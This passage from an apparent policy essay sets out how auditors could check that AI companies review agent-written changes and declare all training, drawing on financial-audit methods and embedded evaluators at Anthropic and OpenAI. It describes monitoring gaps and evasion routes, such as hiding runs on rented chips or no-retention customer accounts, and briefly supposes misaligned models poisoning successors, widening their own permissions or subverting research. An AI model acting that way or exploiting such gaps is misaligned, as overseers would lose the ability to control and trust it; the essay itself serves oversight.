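The auditor also has to check the other rows of the table. The number of chips should come from purchase and rental records, because the scheduler may not list them all. The idle hours could hide twice as much work as the unexplained ones, so the auditor should check that the supposedly idle machines drew little electricity. Declared jobs may have false labels. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not improve its models' abilities, with each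 project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used.

Even a perfect reconciliation covers only the chips the auditor knows about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company could rent chips from someone else or have a partner do the work, though its payments might reveal the arrangement or an employee might report it.

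### Protecting secrets

Detailed records of how a company trains its models would be valuable to competitors and thieves. AI companies usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that disclosing it was a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

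Hashes reduce this problem because an outsider can hold them without seeing the records. If a dispute arises, the company shows the auditor the original entry, and the auditor checks that it matches the hash. If an entry is short and can only be "approved" or "refused", an outsider could work out which it is by calculating both hashes and seeing which one fits. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash.

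Investigators also need to report to the public, even when they can't publish all their evidence. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's public report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A statement like this tells readers whether the investigators think the redactions changed the findings, though readers still can't check the evidence themselves.

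Customers' secrets are harder to accommodate, because some customers have agreements that the AI company won't store what they send. Anthropic's *Previous goals* acknowledges that offering this to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. In May 2026 Anthropic decided not to set a new public goal on data retention, although it was working on better practices for some future models. For jobs under these agreements, Dean and Larsen would log the account, the chips and the amount of text, but not the text itself. Someone inside an AI company could therefore hide research by running it through one of these customer accounts. The company should bar its own staff and agents from using such accounts, and the auditor should check who owns the largest ones.

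### Protecting the people in the records

Agent transcripts also record what engineers asked for, how often they made mistakes and sometimes what they think of their managers. Anthropic's planned system would look for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Human insiders can sabotage a model too, so there is a reasonable case for including them. But staff who expect managers to read everything will move their frank discussions elsewhere, and the records will become less useful.

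The invented company could replace names in transcripts with codes and let only a small team outside the research groups look up the names behind them. It should tell staff what it records, log everyone who searches the records and forbid managers from using the records in performance reviews. Approval records should keep real names, because an auditor has to know who approved a protected change.

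Monitoring may also expose people who report wrongdoing. Software that looks for suspicious insiders would probably flag an engineer who collects evidence for a regulator, since someone stealing secrets would open many of the same files. The company therefore needs a reporting channel that its monitoring doesn't cover. If the software flags someone who has used that channel, a person outside the research leadership should decide what happens next.

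### When records are not enough

Employees can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a training run on rented chips or a manager's instruction to approve changes without reading them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could interview or survey technical staff at AI companies to learn about risks. An auditor could do the same, and might ask everyone the same questions so that nobody can tell who raised a concern.

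Anthropic has internal channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, including an anonymous one. Anonymity offers less protection when only four people knew about a training run. An internal channel is also little use if the complaint concerns the people who run it, so staff should be able to go directly to the outside auditor.

Legal protections for whistleblowers may not cover someone who reports that a company broke its own voluntary policy, because breaking the policy may not be illegal. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommends making it illegal for an AI company to lie about whether it is following its safety framework. Existing protections could then cover an employee who reported such a lie.

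Dean and Larsen similarly want companies to publish their computing figures in documents that carry liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. The threat of punishment would not stop a group of employees from hiding work from their leadership, but it would give the leadership a strong reason to listen when someone reports it.

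## Testing whether the rules were followed

Two approvals on a change don't prove that anyone read it, so an auditor can't rely on the records alone. Internal and external reviewers can use the same procedure, so an outsider can repeat part of the company's audit to see whether the results match.

Financial auditors have already worked out most of this procedure. In their terms, a control is anything a company does to prevent or catch mistakes, such as requiring a second approval. *AS 2201* is the US standard for auditing the controls behind a listed company's accounts. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that do those audits. The US Government Accountability Office's manual for its own financial audits, GAO (2026), covers sampling in more detail.

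### The audit procedure

The auditor begins by writing down what would count as an exception, a case where someone or something did not follow a rule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend fixing the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone sees results, as scientists do when they register an experiment in advance. Otherwise an auditor who finds an awkward case can decide afterwards that it doesn't count. No detailed criteria for frontier AI are generally accepted yet, but rules about approval are fairly easy to turn into tests:

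| Rule | What the auditor compares | What counts as an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent people approve the final version | The version each person approved, the version merged, and the people named in the agent's transcript | Approval of an earlier version, or by someone who instructed the agent |
| Authors don't alter the tests that judge their work | The files in the change request and the author of each test | The same person or model wrote both |
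| No agent approves a change to permissions | The access system's log | Any permission that an agent approved |
| A second machine rebuilds each program | The fingerprints of the two files | A mismatch that nobody explained before the program ran |
| A limited trial comes before wider use | The dates of both | Wider use before the trial ended |

Next, the auditor asks whether each rule would work if everyone followed it. A rule that required approval from "a colleague" would fail this test, because the colleague might have helped to instruct the agent. The PCAOB recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one item through the whole process, using the same records and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks people what they are supposed to do. Following one grader change from the agent's instructions to the training run might reveal that engineers set the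 grader's time limit on a web page outside the repository.

A well-designed rule also has to be applied throughout the quarter by people with the authority and competence to do so. The auditor therefore reads the full history of the repository's settings and examines changes from every week. A quarter without incidents is not enough to show that the rule was followed. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts, and a model's good behavior is equally weak evidence that anyone reviewed its training code.

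PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. To re-perform an approval, the auditor gives a qualified person the material the original approvers had, but not their decision, and asks whether the change should be approved. The sample should include some changes that the original approvers rejected, or the person will soon learn to approve everything. A different decision isn't automatically an exception, since competent people disagree, but the original approver should be able to explain the difference.

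Interviews alone can't establish that a control works, but they help explain exceptions and suggest where to look for more. An auditor might ask approvers to name the last person who pressed them to hurry and to explain what they do when they can't follow a change. Comprehension audits would test approvers' understanding more thoroughly.

The auditor then grades each exception by the weakness behind it, using PCAOB's three grades. A deficiency is a control that fails to prevent or catch errors in time. A significant deficiency is one that needs the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through. Severity depends on what could have gone wrong, even if nothing did. Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness, but another control that would have caught the error can lower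 the grade.

Financial auditors can measure materiality in money, but AI auditors have no equivalent unit. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change must be before an AI audit needs updating. A review standard could define a material weakness as a reasonable possibility that a protected change will shape a successor model without informed approval from two independent people.

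Finally, the company fixes the cause, and the auditor tests the new control once it has run long enough to judge. Financial auditing has a separate standard, the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, for reporting whether a material weakness from an earlier report still exists.

### How many changes to check

Suppose a share *f* of all changes broke a rule. One change drawn at random is fine with probability 1 − f, and n changes are all fine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. If the auditor wants a probability p of finding at least one exception, then:

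1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = p

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

For a 90% chance of detection at a 5% failure rate, n is −2.303 divided by −0.0513, or 44.9, so the auditor needs to check 45 changes. For a 99% chance at a 25% failure rate, n is 16.01, which rounds up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the same two sample sizes for comprehension audits, and GAO also uses 45.

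| Share of changes that broke a rule | Sample for a 90% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Sampling is good at finding common failures but often misses rare ones. To have a 90% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one of every thousand changes, the auditor has to examine about 2,300 changes. At half an hour each, that would take 1,150 hours, almost three times as long as the invented company spends approving its protected changes.

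The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every exception in the sample. An auditor who overlooks one in five exceptions needs 57 changes instead of 45. The formula also assumes that individual changes are drawn at random from the whole list. Ninety changes from a single week are weak evidence about the other twelve weeks. If two sites apply the rules differently, GAO advises sampling and judging them separately.

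An auditor also can't keep sampling until the result improves. Under GAO's table, a company passes with no exceptions in 45 items, one in 78 or two in 105. GAO tells auditors who find one exception in 45 not to examine another 33 and pass the company if those are clean. A company with a true failure rate of 5% would pass the original test about 10% of the time, and that would rise to about 14% with the second chance.

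### One quarter at the invented company

Suppose an auditor visits the invented company in July to examine the 20,000 changes made from April to June. Before drawing a sample, the auditor checks that the list of changes is complete by tracing programs that ran during the quarter back to their change requests.

The auditor examines all 400 protected changes, because GAO's usual tolerance of 5% would allow 20 of them to go without proper approval, and one bad grader could spoil a model. If the company can't produce the transcript for a change, and no other evidence shows whether the rules were followed, the auditor counts the change as an exception so that the company can't improve its results by losing files. GAO requires the same treatment for missing documents.

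Software checks every file touched by the other 19,600 changes against the inventory of protected components. The auditor also reads 90 of these changes in full, chosen at random, mainly to see whether each was in the right tier, since the software can't detect a component that is missing from the inventory.

None of the 90 sampled changes contains an exception. The auditor can therefore be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, but can't exclude a rate just under 5%, which would mean about 980 failures, more than twice the number of protected changes. If the true rate were 1%, or 196 changes, a sample of 90 would still contain no exceptions 40% of the time.

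Among the 400 protected changes, the auditor finds two exceptions. GAO lists five elements of a finding: the criteria, the condition, the cause, the possible effect and a recommendation. The auditor writes them up as follows:

| Element | Change 131, to the program that removes duplicate training documents | Change 288, to a grader for programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Two people must approve the final version | Neither approver may have instructed the agent |
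| Condition | An agent edited the code after both approvals, and the repository merged it | One approver had written part of the agent's instructions, using a colleague's session |
| Cause | A server move switched off the setting that cancels old approvals, for three hours | The repository checks who submitted a change but not who instructed the agent |
| Possible effect | Unreviewed code could alter the training data | A person could approve work based on their own mistake |
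| Grade | Significant deficiency | Material weakness |
| Recommendation | Check the settings after every server move, and review anything merged during a lapse | Block approval by anyone named in the agent's session records |

Both changes turn out to be harmless. The late edit to change 131 only renamed a variable, and two new approvers accept change 288 as it stands. The two get different grades because their causes differ. The company's nightly check had found and restored the missing setting behind change 131, and the auditor confirms that nobody edited any other change after approval during those three hours. The gap behind change 288 was open all quarter, and the repository accepts a test change that the auditor submits with the same arrangement.

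The company gets a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records its response. The invented company's auditor then gives this opinion:

> The company did not effectively control changes to protected components from 1 April to 30 June. Its repository allowed people who had instructed an agent to approve that agent's work. The auditor examined all 400 protected changes and found one such approval and one edit merged without any approval. The auditor also tested 90 of the other 19,600 changes, chosen at random, and found no exceptions, but as many as 980 of the 19,600 could have broken a rule (99% confidence). This opinion does not cover whether the company's models are safe. It lapses if the company changes its approval rules or repository settings, gives agents new permissions, or starts using a new model to write protected code.

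The company might reasonably object that 398 of its 400 protected changes followed the rules. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. If the repository had normally blocked such approvals and one had slipped through because of mistaken identity, the auditor could have rated the failure as less serious than a material weakness. But under the PCAOB's rules, a single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, a formal statement that the company's controls are not effective. That seems right here, because only good habits prevented the same thing from happening to the other 399 changes.

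PCAOB's rules also bar the auditor from claiming that the company had no lesser deficiencies, because the audit wasn't designed to find them all. If the company had restricted the auditor's work, for example by withholding the agents' instructions, the rules would have required the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

The company changes the repository on 20 July. The auditor submits the forbidden approval again, and the repository blocks it. The auditor then examines every protected change from the next 30 days, about 130, before reporting that the weakness is gone. Since the weakness probably existed before April, the auditor also searches earlier quarters for approvals like the one on change 288.

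### Planting faults to test the reviewers

An audit of approvals can show that the right people signed, but it gives only indirect evidence of how many faults they miss. A seeded-fault test measures this directly. Someone outside the research teams puts a known fault into a realistic change, submits it in the usual way and checks whether the approvers notice it. The repository must block the change even if both approvers accept it, so that the fault can't reach a model. The tester gives the auditor a sealed list of the faults beforehand, so that nobody can later leave out the ones the approvers missed.

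Suppose the invented company plants 20 faults in a quarter and its approvers catch 15, or 75%. In the same quarter they find 30 real faults. If planted and real faults are equally hard to spot, those 30 are about 75% of the real ones, so there were about 40 and the approvers missed about 10. But with only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which means the approvers could have missed anywhere from 3 to 29 real faults.

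The estimate is probably optimistic, because a fault that someone can quickly invent and describe may be easier to find than one that came from a misunderstanding. Faults that once got past the company's own reviewers make better tests, provided the approvers don't remember them.

The test can also show whether two approvers catch more faults than one. If each approver catches 60% of the faults when working alone, two independent approvers should together miss 16%. A pair that misses far more may be relying on each other, or may tend to miss the same faults.

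Reviewing twenty planted changes would take about 20 hours, or 5% of the time the invented company spends reviewing protected changes. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful than usual, which biases the measurement but is useful in itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. No AI company appears to have published a seeded-fault test of the people who approve its changes.

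Chan and colleagues also propose controlled experiments in which an AI system tries to subvert research, to measure how often the company's oversight catches it.

### Tracing how real faults got through

Real faults are more convincing evidence than planted ones, but a company learns about them late. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company takes random samples of AI-generated work, such as change requests, data analyses and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what faults were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before use or only after use. The company then reports how many items had faults and how long the faults took to find.

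The results are easy to misread. Protected changes may appear to have more faults than ordinary ones simply because people examine them more closely. The latest quarter will usually look better than older ones because some of its faults haven't surfaced yet. A fair comparison would count only faults found within a fixed period after each change is merged, such as 90 days. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes, and that people can disagree about what counts as a fault in a piece of research. They expect this measure to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight.

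Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such investigation. On 26 March the company changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so Claude went on working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug had gone unnoticed through multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company didn't fix it until 10 April.

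Anthropic then reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. In response, the company gave its AI reviewer access to more repositories. The retrospective was useful because it identified a specific gap in the reviewer's access. It is weak evidence about the newer model, since it covers one already known bug and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the model raised. Opus 4.7 also came out only after the bug was fixed.

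The same investigation covered an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed weeks of testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Users had complained about the results in both cases, but they wouldn't complain about a faulty grader or data filter.

### How audits go wrong

An auditor who checks only the paperwork can confirm that a policy exists, that every form is complete and that every change has two names on it, but not that anyone read the code. Bodkin and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard under which both Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates, checks whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that a brief audit, which takes most of what a company says at face value, can't detect gaps between the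 company's documents and its practice.

Stronger tests can expose an audit that checked only paperwork. The files may be perfect, but approvers miss most planted faults, or a second reviewer rejects changes that they accepted. Approval times can also reveal the problem. If people at the invented company approved 600-line changes within two minutes of opening them, they would have signed off without really reviewing them.

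An audit can also fail because the audited team chooses the sample. Most people asked for 45 typical changes would pick ones with tidy records. The formula for sample size applies only to random draws, so an auditor who finds no violations in 45 hand-picked changes can't conclude anything about the rest. The auditor can compare the chosen changes with the full list. If the chosen ones are shorter or better documented than the rest, or mostly the work of two careful engineers, the auditor should discard them and draw a new sample at random. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs to catch companies that disclose selectively.

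Even a random sample becomes less informative if the team knows what the auditor will test. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year. If the auditor of the invented company always examined June, the team might take less care with approvals in April and May.

The remaining problem is that a sound conclusion can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. If the invented company's auditor publishes the April-to-June opinion in mid-August, engineers and agents will have merged about 185 more protected changes by then. Someone can detect the problem by checking whether the settings, permissions and models described in the opinion still match those in use.

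Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates should state the conditions they depend on and be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. Choosing the conditions is difficult. An opinion that lapsed after every protected change would lapse about six times a working day, and people would soon ignore it. The invented auditor's opinion depends on the approval process instead, so it remains in force after an ordinary change to a grader but ends when a new model writes protected code. The company trains three models a year, so even a favourable opinion would probably last no more than about four months.

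Full audits can't follow every update. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. They would leave settings and other fast-changing parts to automated monitoring. At the invented company, software could check the repository's settings every few minutes and alert the auditor when one changes. The auditor would then have learned of the three-hour lapse behind change 131 in May, while the people involved still remembered what they had done.

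## Choosing the auditors and what they may see

The invented company's auditor found the flaw behind change 288 only because the company let the auditor read the instructions given to its agents. An auditor with less access could have followed the same procedure and reported that every protected change had two approvals. The value of a finding therefore depends partly on who did the audit, what they could see and whether they could risk displeasing the company.

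### Who could do the audit

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Knows the systems and staff best | Potentially everything, all year | Weakest, because the company is the employer | Whatever the board grants |
| Hired outside auditor | Has seen other companies but must learn this one | What the contract allows, for weeks or months | Better, though the company chooses and often pays | Usually none, but can refuse a favourable opinion |
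| Embedded assessor | Learns how people really work | Close to an employee's, within an agreed scope | May weaken as assessors make friends | Usually none, but can warn the board and the public |
| Government inspector | Varies, and may lack technical staff | What the law allows, even if the company objects | Strongest toward the company, but exposed to politics | Can have legal force |

An embedded assessor is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could already have tried to poison its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Apollo,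 a safety organisation, has an interest in the argument because it wants to be such an assessor. Still, as Apollo points out, the break-in at Hugging Face arose well before any final version existed.

Outsiders can also find things that insiders have missed. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can compare companies too, which no company's own audit department could do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

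Only internal auditors can watch every week of the year, so it matters whom they report to. At the invented company, the research director approves each new model. If the internal auditor reported to the research director, the director would set the budget of someone whose adverse findings would delay the director's own models. The head of internal audit should report instead to a committee of board members who don't run research or products. That committee should appoint the auditor, set the auditor's pay and budget, and have sole power to dismiss the auditor. The chief executive's office can handle administrative matters such as desks and holidays.

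A board also wants the company to succeed, and may not understand the findings. The internal auditor should therefore be free to meet the outside auditor without executives present. Anyone on call at the invented company may stop a training run, so the internal auditor should have at least that power.

### What each level of assurance can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when an audit at that level would be practical.

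| Level | Duration | Access | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and decisions, parts of the training data, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
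| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, all relevant staff, and authority to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware itself | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. Audits at either level can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception.

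Brundage and colleagues don't grade claims about self-improvement one by one. Their lists of what each level can and can't detect suggest roughly the following:

| Claim | Lowest adequate level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a rule requiring two approvals | AAL-1 | The auditor can read the rule |
| People followed the rule in the areas examined | AAL-2 | The auditor has to compare the rule with logs and interviews |
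| The company tested its new model as described | AAL-2 | The auditor has to repeat some of the tests |
| No agent anywhere in the company can widen its own permissions | AAL-3 | The exception could be in a system that a sample missed |
| No undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations took place | AAL-3 | The auditor needs complete accounts of computing power |
| No undeclared training took place at all | AAL-4 | A small run is easy to hide, and someone may have falsified the records |

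An auditor can confirm that a policy exists from one document, but showing that no undeclared training took place means accounting for every place where it could have happened. The invented company's 9 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations, for example, are just too few for a run of 10²⁵ but enough to retrain an existing model many times. The auditor can't be certain even at AAL-4, where Brundage and colleagues accept that a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

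A company that publishes an AAL-1 report under the heading "no runaway self-improvement" would be claiming far more than the auditor could know. The auditor's opinion should therefore state the assurance level beside each claim, since a single audit may support some claims much better than others.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a large developer. At $3 an hour each, the invented company's 100,000 chips cost about $650 million a quarter, so $1 million would run them for a little over three hours.

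### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review METR completed in spring 2026 shows what a capable outsider can do with documents and correspondence, without working inside the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had claimed there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace its own entry-level researchers, and treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to support its argument.

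METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists what METR saw. Besides public material and its own tests of Claude models, METR had an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and summaries of the company's follow-up conversations with survey participants.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low.

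The wording may also have pushed people toward that answer. The survey's opening line told staff that the company would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

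METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. It remained uncertain whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low, which was a step in the report's argument. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating automation of AI research as an early indicator of automation in fields such as biology.

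METR wrote two versions. One reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version drops two criticisms:

- One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the company could properly say only that fifteen people put the chance below 50%. METR had rated this a significant issue.
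- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffold, but the report left out that word and so slightly overstated the result. METR had rated this a minor issue.

The conclusion was the same in both versions. METR published them together and recommended the original to readers, which seems the right practice. Each has an appendix explaining the differences, so readers of either can learn about the miscounted answer.

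The terms were weak, though. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The review took from 6 March to the end of April and didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. An outsider who starts only when a report is finished will often be reviewing a model that the developer has already surpassed.

### Six assessors inside Anthropic

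Anthropic changed its terms for METR in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's reason is that some safety evidence is useful to attackers or competitors, so the company can't show it to the public but can show it to someone who reports conclusions. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company provides their equipment and workspace and may require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

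Five days after the announcement, METR published another review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could still have vetoed the result. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

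Without the veto, Anthropic can still limit what the public learns by redacting evidence, as it did heavily in METR's assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up.

### Four organisations inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The four agreements are narrower than that:

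| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what employees say without confirmation |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training, to find and fix problems | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
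| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its report, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose that.

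This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but weakens one of the best sources an auditor has. Suppose an engineer says that a manager told the team to approve changes without reading them. If the manager said it aloud, there is no record, and the company is unlikely to confirm it. The auditor could at least use the tip to decide which approvals to examine.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot beginning in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, pays for computing power but not for the work, and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

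The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap in oversight of self-improvement. A new model can spend months helping to build the next one before it is released itself, and it may never be released. A better rule would let the assessor publish such findings after a fixed period, with technical details removed if necessary.

OpenAI's principles also include time for the company to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a protocol for these periods. Delaying publication makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less sense for a finding that people skipped their reviews. The invented company trains a new model about every four months, so a 90-day delay would take up three quarters of the time between models.

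NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported objections from safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

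Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. Transluce's six-week review is closer to AAL-1, although its access to internal tests and transcripts goes somewhat further. Apollo's four-month review, with access to training data, looks more like AAL-2. Neither auditor has the authority to examine any system or decision it chooses, which AAL-3 would require.

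The four assignments also concern models, tests and monitors. None requires auditors to find out whether people gave informed approval to the changes that shaped a successor. A review standard would need to add that task and give auditors access to code review records, agents' instructions and the people who approve changes.

### What certificates and checklists add

Bodkin and colleagues note that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates held by Anthropic and OpenAI cover model development as well as products. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs itself, for example whether it has set policies and made someone responsible for carrying them out. This is worth checking because a company needs a process for approving changes before its staff can follow one.

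But a certifier could confirm that the invented company has an approval process without noticing that its repository lets engineers approve work they told an agent to do. The certificate is therefore evidence that a policy exists. It is weak evidence that people followed the policy in a particular quarter, and no evidence about whether undeclared training took place.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives evaluators a checklist for documenting the conditions they worked under, including their independence, their access and how openly they could report. Transluce will use it in its report on OpenAI. Readers could then see whether an evaluator who reached a reassuring conclusion had free access to the documents or had asked for them and been refused.

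The checklist's minimum is too low for this purpose. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who do the work. An auditor could meet every condition without ever seeing a change request. A review standard should require the AEF-1 disclosures and add those three kinds of access.

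### Who pays, and who knows whom

A company can easily weaken an audit by choosing an auditor that is afraid of losing its business. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial criteria. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and is funded by donations. However, it accepts free access and AI usage from companies, and it can't do the assessments without the access.

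In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

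The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. The social ties are also a weakness, but they don't show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and its survey miscounted. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't make the assessor stricter.

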